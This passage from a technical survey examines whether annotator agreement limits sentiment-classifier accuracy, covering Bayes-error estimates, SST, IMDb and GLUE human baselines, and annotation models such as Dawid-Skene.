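With 51 readers, the model would match the majority about 93% of the time on the sentence that splits readers 60 to 40. The readers would disagree as much as before, but the gold label would be more predictable. The highest possible accuracy therefore depends on both how researchers produce the labels and how people read the texts.

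With more than two labels, a model that picks the most common one still matches a random reader at least as often as a second reader does. The chance that two readers agree is the sum of the squares of the labels' shares, and that sum can't exceed the largest share.

A dataset's accuracy ceiling is the average of the ceilings for its individual texts. Suppose readers are unanimous on 85% of texts and split 60 to 40 on the other 15%. Two readers then agree on 92.8% of the texts (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.52). The ceiling is 94.0% if each gold label comes from one reader and 94.7% if it comes from a majority of three.

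Other datasets with the same agreement have different ceilings:

| How readers disagree | Two readers agree | Ceiling, one reader's label | Ceiling, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split on 14.4% of texts, unanimous on the rest | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Split 60 to 40 on 15% of texts, unanimous on the rest | 92.8% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| 3.7% of readers dissent on every text | 92.8% | 96.3% | 99.6% |

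The highest possible accuracy equals the rate of agreement between readers only if every disputed text splits them exactly in half. Otherwise it is higher, by an amount that depends on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few texts or spread over many. A single agreement figure doesn't show which is the case.

The financial experts' 77.1% agreement is therefore compatible with a much higher ceiling on accuracy. If every tweet were equally ambiguous and had only two plausible labels, a model could match a single expert nearly 87% of the time. The true ceiling is probably lower, since some tweets must be clearer than others, but agreement of 77.1% is no reason to stop work at 76.0%. The classifier had already passed the supposed limit on another measure, with an average F1 score for positive and negative tweets of 50.8%, compared with 49.4% between experts.

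### Simulated annotators and real systems

The calculation assumes that the model can identify the more common label. In practice, it has to learn to do this from labels given by people who disagree. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can learn this.

In their first experiment, two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes based on a single number for each item. Every answer was partly random, but the higher the number, the more likely each annotator was to answer "positive". For an item with the value 1, for example, each said "positive" 73% of the time. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled a different half of 1,000 training items. The researchers then trained a simple logistic regression classifier on the training labels.

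Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. Random deviations in the training labels largely cancelled out, so the classifier learned the more common answer even though neither annotator gave it reliably.

Both simulated annotators followed the same rule, so the experiment also applies to one person who labels the test items twice. A model's accuracy can therefore exceed people's agreement with their own earlier labels, such as the 78.2% for English tweets.

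Real annotators differ from each other, and real models miss things that people notice. Richie and colleagues' second experiment varied four conditions:

- how much the annotators' thresholds for "positive" differed
- how consistently each annotator answered
- how much the annotators relied on a second cue that the model couldn't see
- whether the model always gave its preferred answer or answered partly at random

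They ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations, and the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46.

Differences between the annotators increased the model's lead. If one annotator calls faint praise positive and another requires enthusiasm, a model trained on both learns a threshold in between, which is closer to each annotator's threshold than those two are to each other. The model was also ahead in the combination that the researchers considered realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the annotators, slightly different thresholds and a moderately important hidden cue.

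In all eight combinations where the model fell short, the annotators used the hidden cue. In seven of them, the model also answered partly at random, which few classifiers do. In the eighth, the annotators shared a threshold, answered very consistently and gave the hidden cue half as much weight as the visible one.

Two people who both notice cues such as irony will agree with each other about a review's sentiment more often than with a program that only counts words. Richie and colleagues suggest that most older models missed so many of these cues that they scored below human agreement, which made agreement look like a ceiling on accuracy. Low agreement is still a reason to expect low scores, since agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 across simulations in their first experiment.

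The same explanation could account for some of Mozetič and colleagues' evidence for their hypothesis. Their Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. A limit set by annotator agreement would produce this plateau, but a simple classifier also stops improving once it has learned all it can from its inputs.

Some of their other results contradict the hypothesis. The Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378, although the annotators' agreement was only 0.367. Mozetič and colleagues responded that agreement below 0.4 is too low to indicate how difficult a task is. That is sensible advice about poor annotation, but it excludes the strongest evidence against a ceiling. On the tweets about American companies, agreement was above that cut-off, at 0.438, and the classifier's score was still slightly higher than the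 agreement. Mozetič and colleagues pointed out that few of these tweets had been labelled twice, which made the agreement figure less reliable.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the argument that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on machine performance, and for exceptions to it. They quote six papers that state or imply this ceiling without citing a source, and neither they nor a professional literature search service could find one. Two of the quotations concern a limit on how well researchers can measure performance. That limit is easier to defend, because unreliable labels make it harder to tell a good program from a slightly better one.

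The search service also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the agreement between annotators. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in courtroom testimony and spotting misplaced stress in French speakers' German.

These 20 systems don't show how common such results are, because the service was looking for exceptions. Some comparisons are also doubtful, because researchers usually report F1 for the system but kappa for the annotators, and only kappa corrects for chance. The two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as in marking medical terms in a long text, but not when there are only two common labels. Two annotators who agree on 80% of sentences can have a kappa of 0.60, and a program with an F1 of 0.70 would not have beaten them.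 Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure for people and the model.

### The ceiling for writer labels

In the IMDb corpus and the Cornell reviews, the gold label comes from the writer's rating, so the highest possible accuracy depends on how well the text predicts that rating. Disagreement among readers doesn't determine it.

When labels come from the writers' own ratings, the highest possible accuracy depends on how well the text predicts those ratings, not on how far readers agree. Readers might split evenly over whether 100 reviews are favourable if each praises a film at length and then describes one serious flaw. If 95 of the writers gave low ratings, a model that had learned this pattern could still be right 95% of the time. Readers might all call another 100 polite, mildly approving reviews positive, but if ten of the writers gave low ratings, no model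 could do better than 90% without some further clue in the texts.

Readers often agree with each other more than with the reviewer, as the crowdworkers who guessed film ratings did, so their agreement could easily overstate the highest possible accuracy on labels taken from reviewers' own ratings. Leaving out middling ratings raises the highest possible accuracy, because it removes the reviews whose wording is least likely to show whether they are positive or negative.

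The highest possible accuracy also depends on the information available to the model. A lukewarm review from a critic who rarely praises anything may come with a high rating, and a model that can identify the critic can use this. The Cornell dataset limits the number of reviews per author, which reduces this advantage. For the Cornell snippets, the model has to predict a whole review's verdict from one sentence, so the highest possible accuracy is presumably lower than for full reviews.

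### Three judges and five classes

SST's gold labels come from averaging readers' ratings and dividing the averages into classes, so the formulas for majority votes don't apply directly. If three other people had rated a sentence, the average would have been slightly different and might have fallen into another class. The highest possible accuracy depends on how often that would happen.

The published variance of the ratings allows a rough estimate. It implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1. The average of three ratings varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 / √3, or 0.075. Each of the five classes is 0.2 wide. If the averages follow a bell curve, the chance that a sentence gets its most likely label is as follows:

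| Average rating if all readers judged the sentence | Position in its class | Three judges | Twelve judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Middle | 82% | 99% |
| 0.65 | Halfway to the boundary | 72% | 91% |
| 0.60 | On the boundary | 50% | 50% |

These are also the highest expected accuracies on such sentences for a model that predicts exactly how readers in general would rate them. More judges would help with most sentences but not with those on a boundary, where either label would still be equally likely. The figures are approximate because the published variance covers all phrases in the corpus, most of them shorter than a sentence, and some sentences surely divide readers more than others.

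The problem is much smaller with two classes. The neutral band, from 0.4 to 0.6, separates the positive and negative classes of SST-2. A sentence that averages 0.65 among all readers has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of averaging 0.4 or less among three judges. This is consistent with how rarely labels reversed when new readers labelled the development set.

The neutral band still lets in some uncertain sentences. By the same calculation, a sentence that readers in general would rate exactly neutral has about an 18% chance of getting an average outside the band. If it does, it enters SST-2 as positive or negative with equal probability, and any model has only a 50% chance of matching its label. How much this lowers the highest possible accuracy depends on how many such sentences the corpus contains, which can't be read directly from the released averages.

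### Estimating the ceiling from readers' votes

When researchers have many votes for each text, they can estimate the ceiling without training a model. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach the Bayes error, and the accuracy ceiling is 100% minus that rate. For two classes, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it as

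Bayes error = average of min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that text i gets the label "positive", so the formula averages the share of the less common label. In the example dataset, this share is 0 for 85% of texts and 0.4 for the other 15%, so the average is 0.06 and the highest possible accuracy is 94.0%.

The method requires no texts and only a modest number of probabilities. If researchers knew the exact probabilities for 1,821 random sentences, the number in the SST-2 test set, their estimate of the highest possible accuracy would be within 1.6 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time, according to Ishida and colleagues' formula.

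Researchers never know the exact probabilities, however. They have to use soft labels from a limited number of people, and with few votes per text, the estimated accuracy ceiling is too high on average. Three people can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the minority share is either zero or a third. For a sentence that divides readers 60 to 40, three votes are split 72% of the time, so the estimated minority share averages 0.72 / 3, or 24%, instead of 40%. In the example dataset, three votes per text would give an average estimated ceiling of 96.4%, above the true 94.0%.

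Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this method never overestimates the Bayes error on average, provided the votes come from the same process as the gold labels. Adding votes reduces its bias much faster when most readers lean the same way than when they are nearly evenly split. For a set of images with about 50 votes each, the average error in the estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points. Ishida and colleagues had earlier proved a limit of 55.7 points, which was too loose to be useful.

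Second, the votes and the gold labels must come from the same process. SST's published scores don't meet this requirement because they are average slider positions, not shares of votes. If all three workers placed a sentence at "Somewhat positive", its score would be 0.67. The formula would then give it a 33% chance of a negative label, although no worker had called it negative.

Ushio and colleagues propose correcting distorted scores of this kind with isotonic calibration. The method requires a score for each text that ranks the texts correctly from least to most likely to be positive, and one label per text drawn from the process whose ceiling the researcher wants to know. The program sorts the texts by score, finds the rising series of probabilities that best fits the labels, and applies the formula to those probabilities. Isotonic calibration ranked second of ten methods on each of three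 sets of sentence pairs with 100 votes per pair, in a test of how well each method tracked the effect of errors deliberately added to the labels.

SST's gold labels can't be used for the correction because they come from applying cutoffs to the same scores. Sorting the sentences by score would separate positive from negative perfectly, and the method would give a meaningless maximum accuracy of 100%. Labels from new readers would avoid this, but the result would be the maximum accuracy on those labels, not on SST's.

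*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the highest possible accuracy for text with only a few votes per item. It uses GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per text, and merges the emotions into four sentiment groups. The target is the label of one randomly chosen annotator. Calculating directly from the votes gives a lowest possible error of 22.7%, or an accuracy ceiling of about 77%. Correcting for the small number of votes raises the error to 32.8% and lowers the ceiling to about 67%.

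Careless answers have the opposite effect, because they make texts look more ambiguous than they are. When Inoshita removed an estimate of this noise without correcting for the small number of votes, the estimate of the lowest possible error fell to 17.9%. With so few annotators, the method can't fully separate carelessness from real ambiguity.

These choices determine whether a classifier seems to have reached the highest possible accuracy. The estimated share of one classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and on which of two emotion groupings was used. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had exceeded the highest possible accuracy, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the estimate. After further checks, Inoshita defends only the claim that at least about 33% of the errors are unavoidable.

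In similar two-class tests on irony and offensive language, the most cautious estimates of the lowest possible error were about 14%. Irony at first looked more ambiguous than offensiveness, but most of that difference disappeared once Inoshita removed the estimated noise.

None of these percentages carries over to film reviews. They apply to a single annotator's label, whereas most benchmarks, including SST, combine several people's judgements, which usually makes the gold labels more predictable. SST-2 also leaves out many of the sentences hardest to classify.

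### Scores above the apparent ceiling

A ceiling is an expected score, so a model can exceed it by luck. Suppose a test set has 1,821 sentences with the 85-to-15 mix from the earlier example and one reader's label for each. A model that always gives the more common label for each sentence would average 94.0%, but about one time in six it would score above 94.4%. If researchers test many models and report the best score, that score is more likely to be partly due to luck. A model that has seen the test labels during training can even score 100%, because it can reproduce them without predicting them.

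Models can also exceed an apparent ceiling because the votes used to estimate it came from a different process than the gold labels. Ishida and colleagues found an example in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures sorted into classes such as "cat" and "ship". Its makers searched for pictures by class name, shrank them, and asked people to remove the wrong ones. Later, about 50 people classified each shrunken picture without knowing the search term. They were less certain, and their votes implied a Bayes error higher than the error rate of a Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier.

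Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error rate on a fresh set was still below the estimated limit. When they scored it against labels drawn at random from the 50 people's votes, its error rate rose to that limit or slightly above. The model had learned to predict the original labels, and the votes overstated how uncertain those labels were.

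New readers agreed with 83% of the polar labels in SST's development set, but a model trained on SST can score higher. It learns from thousands of sentences that were rated with the same slider and instructions and divided into classes at the same boundaries, so it can pick up the raters' habits. If SST's workers often rated sentences about sad subjects as negative, as they did with the one praising Moretti's "anatomy of grief", a model could learn to do so too. It would then match the gold labels better than a careful new reader who recognized the praise.

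A program's accuracy against the gold labels can improve without its understanding of reviews improving, and vice versa. Suppose 60% of readers call a sentence positive and 40% call it negative. One program can predict only the more common answer, while another can also explain both readings and predict how many readers will choose each. If the gold label comes from one randomly chosen reader, both programs do best by answering "positive", and both have a 60% chance of being right.

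## Reported scores and human baselines on these corpora

### From word lists to fine-tuned models

The earliest scores on the Cornell reviews come from short lists of words. Pang and colleagues asked two computer science students to list words that would indicate a positive or negative review. A program then labelled each review by which kind of word appeared more often. The two lists sorted 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Words like "dazzling" and "hideous" are good clues but rare, and the first list left 75% of reviews tied. The researchers then made a third list, of fourteen items, after looking at word counts in the data, including the test reviews. It reached 69%, partly by counting question marks, which tend to appear in complaints such as "What was the director thinking?"

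These figures measure how well people can guess which words will be useful. They are sometimes taken for human performance, although nobody in the experiment read reviews and judged them.

The most accurate trained classifier in the 2002 study scored 82.9%. It was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and its input recorded only which words each review contained. When the input also recorded how often each word occurred, accuracy fell to 72.8%.

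Accuracy on single sentences had not exceeded 80% for several years when Socher and colleagues published SST. Their parse-tree model reached 85.4% on the two-class test.

The next large jump came from language models that were first trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of the task. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) lists SST-2 scores of 94.9% for BERT and 95.6% for BigBird, a variant of it. Much of this gain didn't depend on SST's labels. With only 500 labelled examples, BERT scored 88.1%, more than the 2013 program scored with the whole treebank, and using all 67,000 training items added less than seven points.

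Progress on SST-5 seems to have been slower. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026), a study of psychotherapy sessions, uses a BERT model that had the highest known five-class accuracy in 2019. It describes the improvements since then as "very moderate".

### Recent scores without task training

Most recent tests use large language models "zero-shot", with an instruction but no training on the corpus. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) has the most complete set of results for IMDb. Twelve models each classified 10,000 test reviews, half of them positive, and had to answer with one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 96.4%, and the weakest model scored 91.8%. The ranking doesn't follow the models' general ability very closely, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, finished slightly ahead of GPT-4o.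 Newer models have little room left to improve on this test.

*Poodle* (2025) reports that another large language model scores 93.7% on IMDb and that a BERT model trained on 5,000 reviews comes close.

Recent zero-shot scores on SST-2 can be lower than BERT's from 2019. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts for a GPT model and a Gemini model. With the basic prompt, GPT scored 91% and Gemini 85%. Gemini's answers matched the SST label for 99% of negative sentences but only 72% of positive ones. Another prompt raised Gemini's score to 95%.

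The second prompt probably changed Gemini's threshold for calling a sentence positive rather than its ability to understand the sentence. With the first prompt, Gemini probably required clearer praise than SST's raters did. Part of the advantage of fine-tuning on SST-2 is therefore probably that the model learns how those raters tend to label sentences.

Recent five-class results are harder to interpret. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zero-shot macro-F1 scores on SST-5 of 14 to 24 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 to 26 for Mistral 7B. Random guessing among five equally common classes would score 20. The scores within each range differ because the researchers tried different ways of turning the model's word probabilities into a label, which is difficult when labels differ in length, as "very positive" and "positive" do. These scores are a poor guide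 to what current models can do. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models in a similar way. The most accurate, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 80% over SST-5 and four other datasets, so its accuracy on SST-5 alone may be higher or lower.

| Corpus | System | Training on the task | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell reviews | Support vector machine | Yes | 82.9% | Pang and colleagues |
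| SST-2 | Parse-tree network, 2013 | Yes | 85.4% | Socher and colleagues |
| SST-2 | BigBird, 2019 | Yes | 95.6% | Nangia and Bowman |
| SST-2 | GPT model | Prompts only | 85% to 93% | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* |
| SST-2 | Gemini model | Prompts only | 85% to 95% | *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* |
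| SST-5 | Parse-tree network, 2013 | Yes | 45.7% | Socher and colleagues |
| SST-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | Macro-F1 of 14 to 24 | *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* |
| IMDb | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 96.4% | *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* |
| IMDb | GPT-5-chat | None | 96.3% | *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* |

The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) describes a similar split. It cites a comparison on 26 datasets in which large language models did well on simple sentiment tasks but trailed small fine-tuned models on more complex ones. In that comparison, the large models had a clear advantage when only a few labelled examples were available.

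### Why SST-5 scores are so much lower

The 2013 network scored 85.4% on SST-2, which has two classes, and 45.7% on SST-5, which has five, on sentences from the same test set. Guessing explains some of the gap, because a random guess is right half the time with two classes and a fifth of the time with five. But a gap remains after adjusting for this. The network covered 71% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on SST-2, and only 32% on SST-5.

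SST-5 also includes the neutral sentences, where the labels given by both new readers and classifiers differed most often from SST's. Potts and colleagues trained their first DynaSent classifier on more neutral phrases from SST than positive and negative ones combined, so a shortage of examples can't explain the classifiers' trouble with neutral sentences.

The remaining difficulty is judging the strength of sentiment, such as whether a sentence is positive or very positive. Accuracy counts a miss by one class as the same error as a complete reversal, and the average of three ratings is too imprecise to separate neighbouring classes reliably. If sentences were spread evenly over the scale, the rough estimate of the ratings' spread used earlier would limit expected accuracy on SST-5 to about 76%, even for a model that predicted exactly how readers in general would rate each sentence. The same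 imprecision hardly affects SST-2.

Methods that are about equally good at telling positive from negative can differ a lot in how well they judge the strength of sentiment. Socher and colleagues tested a simple method that averages word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) and ignores word order. It scored 80.1% on two classes, slightly more than a support vector machine's 79.4%, but 32.7% on five classes, where the support vector machine scored 40.7%.

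Cook and Song's results suggest that current models are also nearly undecided on many SST-5 sentences. They ran each model with and without a restriction that limited its output to valid labels in a fixed format. The restriction adds no information about the sentence, but it changed 7.5% of Qwen3 14B's SST-5 answers from wrong to right and 8.9% from right to wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, these changes totaled 1.4%. The larger Gemma 4 31B changed its answers on 2.3% of the SST-5 sentences.

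Some five-class accuracy figures for SST are much higher because they include phrases as well as whole sentences. In Socher and colleagues' evaluation, the 2013 network classified 80.7% of all phrases in the trees correctly. Most of those phrases are short and neutral, so this figure is not comparable with a sentence score of 45.7%.

### The human baseline for SST-2

SST-2 is one of nine tasks in GLUE, a widely used benchmark of language understanding. Nangia and Bowman measured how well people do on each task to find out how much room models still had to improve.

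Nangia and Bowman drew 500 sentences at random from the SST-2 test set and had five crowdworkers label each one. Workers first answered 20 practice examples from the development set, and could check their answers against the gold labels and change them. Nangia and Bowman turned away anyone who scored below 65% on these examples, a threshold they deliberately kept low because workers could correct their answers. Pay averaged $17 an hour for the main tasks and $7.60 for the training.

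The majority vote of the five workers matched the gold label on 489 of the 500 sentences (97.8%). This was 2.9 points higher than BERT's score and 2.2 points higher than BigBird's.

With 500 sentences, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.978 × 0.022 / 500) = 0.0066

so the 95% margin is about 1.3 points either way, from 96.5% to 99.1%. The usual formula is a little off this close to 100%, and a better approximation (Wilson's) gives 96.1% to 98.8%. Both allow only for the choice of sentences. A different group of workers might also have scored differently.

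People's lead over the 2019 models is probably real, since chance would rarely produce a gap of 2.2 points. But the baseline is too imprecise to show that a model scoring 98% or 98.5% has beaten people, or that one scoring 97% is still behind them. Even if scored on all 1,821 test sentences, a model would need about 99.2% for its lead to clearly exceed the sampling error. Scoring the model on the same 500 sentences as people would allow a much more precise comparison, because sentences that are hard for everyone would lower both scores equally.

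Nangia and Bowman found that people scored 100% and BERT scored 97.5% on the sentences where all five workers agreed. So all eleven of the majority vote's errors must have been on sentences that divided the workers. BERT's errors on the unanimous sentences, at most a dozen or so, are good candidates for real mistakes, because SST's raters and all five workers leaned the same way.

This comparison favours people somewhat, because their agreement decided which sentences were included. BERT's rise from 94.9% to 97.5% is more informative, because it shows that sentences that divide people are also harder for BERT, even though it was trained on SST's labels and had ample chance to learn the raters' conventions.

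### One reader and five

The 97.8% belongs to a committee, whose majority vote hides many individual slips. If every worker independently matched the gold label with a probability of 86% on each sentence, a majority of five would match it

0.86⁵ + 5 × 0.86⁴ × 0.14 + 10 × 0.86³ × 0.14² = 97.8%

of the time. Real readers' misses are not independent, because some sentences are harder than others, and the workers' individual accuracy was therefore probably well above 86%. Still, a model that scores 96% could be behind the group and ahead of most of its members.

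Potts and colleagues estimated how well single annotators perform on DynaSent. They shuffled each sentence's five responses to create five artificial annotators and scored each one against the gold labels. The average F1 was 88 on the Yelp sentences and 90 on the sentences that crowdworkers wrote to fool a model.

Potts and colleagues call these estimates conservative for two reasons. First, when four workers agree and one doesn't, the dissenter lowers the average heavily. Second, many workers never disagreed with the gold label (614 of 1,280 in the first round and 116 of 244 in the second). Potts and colleagues take the second-round figure as a sign that human performance "can approach perfection".

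The second reason is weaker than it looks, because many workers labelled very few of the development and test sentences. The median worker in the first round labelled 45 sentences, and only about 7% of the sentences in that round are in those two sets, so a typical worker labelled roughly three of them. Someone who matches the gold label 88% of the time would match it on all three about two-thirds of the time.

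Two features of the method also raise the estimates. Each worker's vote helped decide the gold label it was later compared with. Because every sentence in these sets had at least four matching votes, the artificial annotators could not average less than 80% agreement. Potts and colleagues use the figures of 88 and 90 as targets for models on DynaSent, which is reasonable, but the figures don't show how well an ordinary reader would do on unfiltered text.

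### Claims of superhuman performance

By 2023, systems had pushed the human baseline on GLUE as a whole down to 23rd place. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that such rankings don't justify calling the systems superhuman. They looked closely at SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and at GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat the human baselines on six of the ten tasks.

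Declerck and colleagues' most basic objection is that people and systems usually take different tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a small sample of the test set, while systems answered all of it. In the worst case, people saw 3% of the test set. The rules for scoring people also vary, from majority votes to averages of individual scores, and SQuAD's first version compared one arbitrary annotator with the others. Annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and went unreported for one task. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain why people did badly on some tasks.

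They also found wrong and ambiguous gold labels. A system can match such a label by learning an accidental pattern shared by the training and test data. A person who hasn't seen the training data can't, and may have good reason to disagree with the label.

The objection about samples applies to SST-2, because people saw 27% of the test set. The complaints about pay and instructions are weaker here, because the pay was respectable and Nangia and Bowman published their instructions. The objection about accidental patterns is probably the most serious. Nangia and Bowman saw something like it in another GLUE task, judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT scored about 12 F1 points higher than people when it was trained on 364,000 examples, but lower than people when it was trained on 1,000. Nangia and Bowman had found it difficult to write instructions that matched the supplied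 labels, whereas BERT could learn the unwritten rules from the data.

People could also learn such rules with more practice. Linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on a GLUE grammar task in an earlier study, compared with 66.4 for Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman call their baseline a "conservative estimate" in their title, which is probably right for trained readers.

### What the relabelled sentences imply

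Potts and colleagues collected new labels for SST's development set, which provide a second human baseline. They did not calculate that baseline, but their counts are enough to work out a range for it.

The new readers' majority label would correctly predict SST's label on 726 of the 872 polar sentences and get the 7 reversals wrong. The other 139 sentences had no majority for positive or negative, so a two-class test would force a choice. The readers would score 83.3% (726 / 872) if none of those choices matched SST's label, 99.2% (865 / 872) if all of them did, and 91.2% on average if they were made by coin flip.

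The same five readers could therefore appear far worse than BERT or better than any model mentioned here, depending on how they handled the unclear 16% of sentences. Nangia and Bowman's 97.8% is near the top of this range. If the test sentences resemble the development sentences, their workers would have had to agree with SST on about 127 of the 139 unclear cases to reach that score. This is plausible, since readers can often tell which way a mixed sentence leans, and these workers could answer only "positive" or "negative" and had practised on SST's own labels.

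A model that gets 846 answers right on the development set scores about 97%. Even if it matches all 726 undisputed labels, it must also match 120 of the 146 labels that a majority of new readers did not reproduce. It can do that by noticing a slight leaning toward positive or negative, as people apparently can, or by having learned SST's conventions. We can't tell which from the score, because both raise it equally.

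A score of 97% is strong evidence that a model can tell whether a clear opinion is positive or negative. It doesn't show that the model can recognize neutral or mixed sentences, because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels. It also doesn't show whether the 26 misses are the model's mistakes. Up to seven of them could be the sentences with reversed labels, such as "Hilariously inept and ridiculous", where most readers would agree with the model rather than the gold label.

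### Memorized reviews, doubtful labels and small gaps

Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and IMDb and SST have both been public, with their labels, for over a decade. A model may therefore have seen the test reviews during training. *Poodle* acknowledges this possibility for IMDb, and Cook and Song acknowledge it for all five of their datasets, because the models' developers don't document the training data well enough to rule it out.

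The best IMDb models get more than 3% of the labels wrong, so they can't have memorized all of them. Partial memorization could still add a point or two to their accuracy, which is more than the differences people want to measure among the top scores. One test would be to check how often models reproduce labels that conflict with the text. A model that labels "Hilariously inept and ridiculous" as positive has probably learned something about the dataset, either from the test set or from similar training examples.

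*Poodle* also cites a study that avoided contaminated test sets, in which small models trained on human labels slightly outperformed GPT-4. So small models can compete even when the test data hasn't leaked.

Label errors, by contrast, lower the scores of accurate models. A model that judged IMDb's test reviews exactly as careful readers do would disagree with the 183 labels that most readers rejected on the second check and with about half of the 358 on which they were divided. Its score would be at most about 98.6%, and lower if the unchecked reviews contain more errors, so a score of 99.5% would be suspicious.

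The twelve IMDb models' mistakes are consistent with this, overlapping so much that combining the models barely helps. In the study's tests of combinations, the best single model had an error rate of 3.5% and the best combination, of six models, had 3.3%, with a spread of about 0.4 points between test rounds. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* attributes the shared errors to sarcastic and otherwise ambiguous reviews, but wrong labels or similar training data would produce the same overlap. Someone would have to read the reviews that all twelve models missed to find out which explanation is right.

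Many of the gaps between the top models are also too small to show which model is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5-chat is 0.13 points, or 13 reviews in 10,000. Only reviews that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect this lead, and under the study's model of how errors overlap, there would be about 280 of them. If the two models were equally good, the lead would typically vary by about 17 reviews in either direction by chance. The margins of 0.05 and 0.07 points published with the two scores are smaller because they cover only the variation between repeated runs.

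The choice of test reviews can affect a score more than the choice of model. *Poodle* split 10,000 randomly chosen IMDb reviews in half, and the same untrained language model scored 92.6% on one half and 93.7% on the other.

Few comparisons of sentiment models give a margin of error for the difference between scores, which readers need to interpret that difference. Baral and colleagues give one for their Nepali data. Claude Opus 5.5, without task training, had the highest three-class macro-F1, 0.019 above the fine-tuned NepBERTa. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to 0.051, so NepBERTa, the smaller model, could be slightly better.

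## Whether a text has one true sentiment

A model that scores 97% on SST-2 has matched 97% of the gold labels. Whether it classified 97% of the sentences correctly depends on what makes a label correct. Researchers use "ground truth" to mean the fact a label should record, and for sentiment there are at least four candidates for that fact. They lead to different labels for the SST sentence "Nothing is sacred in this gut-buster", on which five new readers split three to two.

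| What the label could be true to | The sentence is positive if | Who could show that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fact about the text | It really is positive, whatever any one reader reports | Nobody directly; researchers estimate the fact from many reports |
| The writer's intention | The critic meant it as praise | The critic |
| The typical response of a stated population | Most readers in that population take it as praise | A larger survey of the same population |
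| Each reader's own judgement | No answer holds for everyone | Only the reader who gave the label |

### A hidden fact that annotators report with error

Researchers who take a majority vote usually assume, more or less, that each text has one true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a statistical model. Their problem came from medicine, where doctors record some things about patients that nobody can check afterwards. In their data, which Walter and Irwig (1988) describe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five rated every patient three times.

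In the model, each annotator has an error table, which lists the probability of each answer for each true label. With two labels, the table only has to record how often the annotator answers "positive" to truly positive texts and to truly negative ones. The model also assumes that annotators answer independently of each other once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares this to one signal that reaches several receivers, each with its own distortion.

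If the error tables are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true label:

P(true label is k) ∝ (share of texts with label k) × (probability of each annotator's answer if the true label is k, multiplied together)

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with three annotators and two categories. Category 1 makes up 20% of the items. Two annotators choose category 1 and the third chooses category 2, but the first two often mistake category 2 for category 1 (40% and 30% of the time), while the third is more reliable. The two products are

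category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so category 2 has a probability of 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, although it lost the vote. Part of this comes from category 2 being more common. With equal shares its probability would still be 66%.

In practice nobody knows the error tables beforehand, and estimating them seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene's method gets around this by alternating between the two:

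1. Give every text a provisional label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true, and count how often each annotator departs from them and how common each label is.
3. Use these counts in the formula to work out new probabilities for every text's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each text in proportion to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

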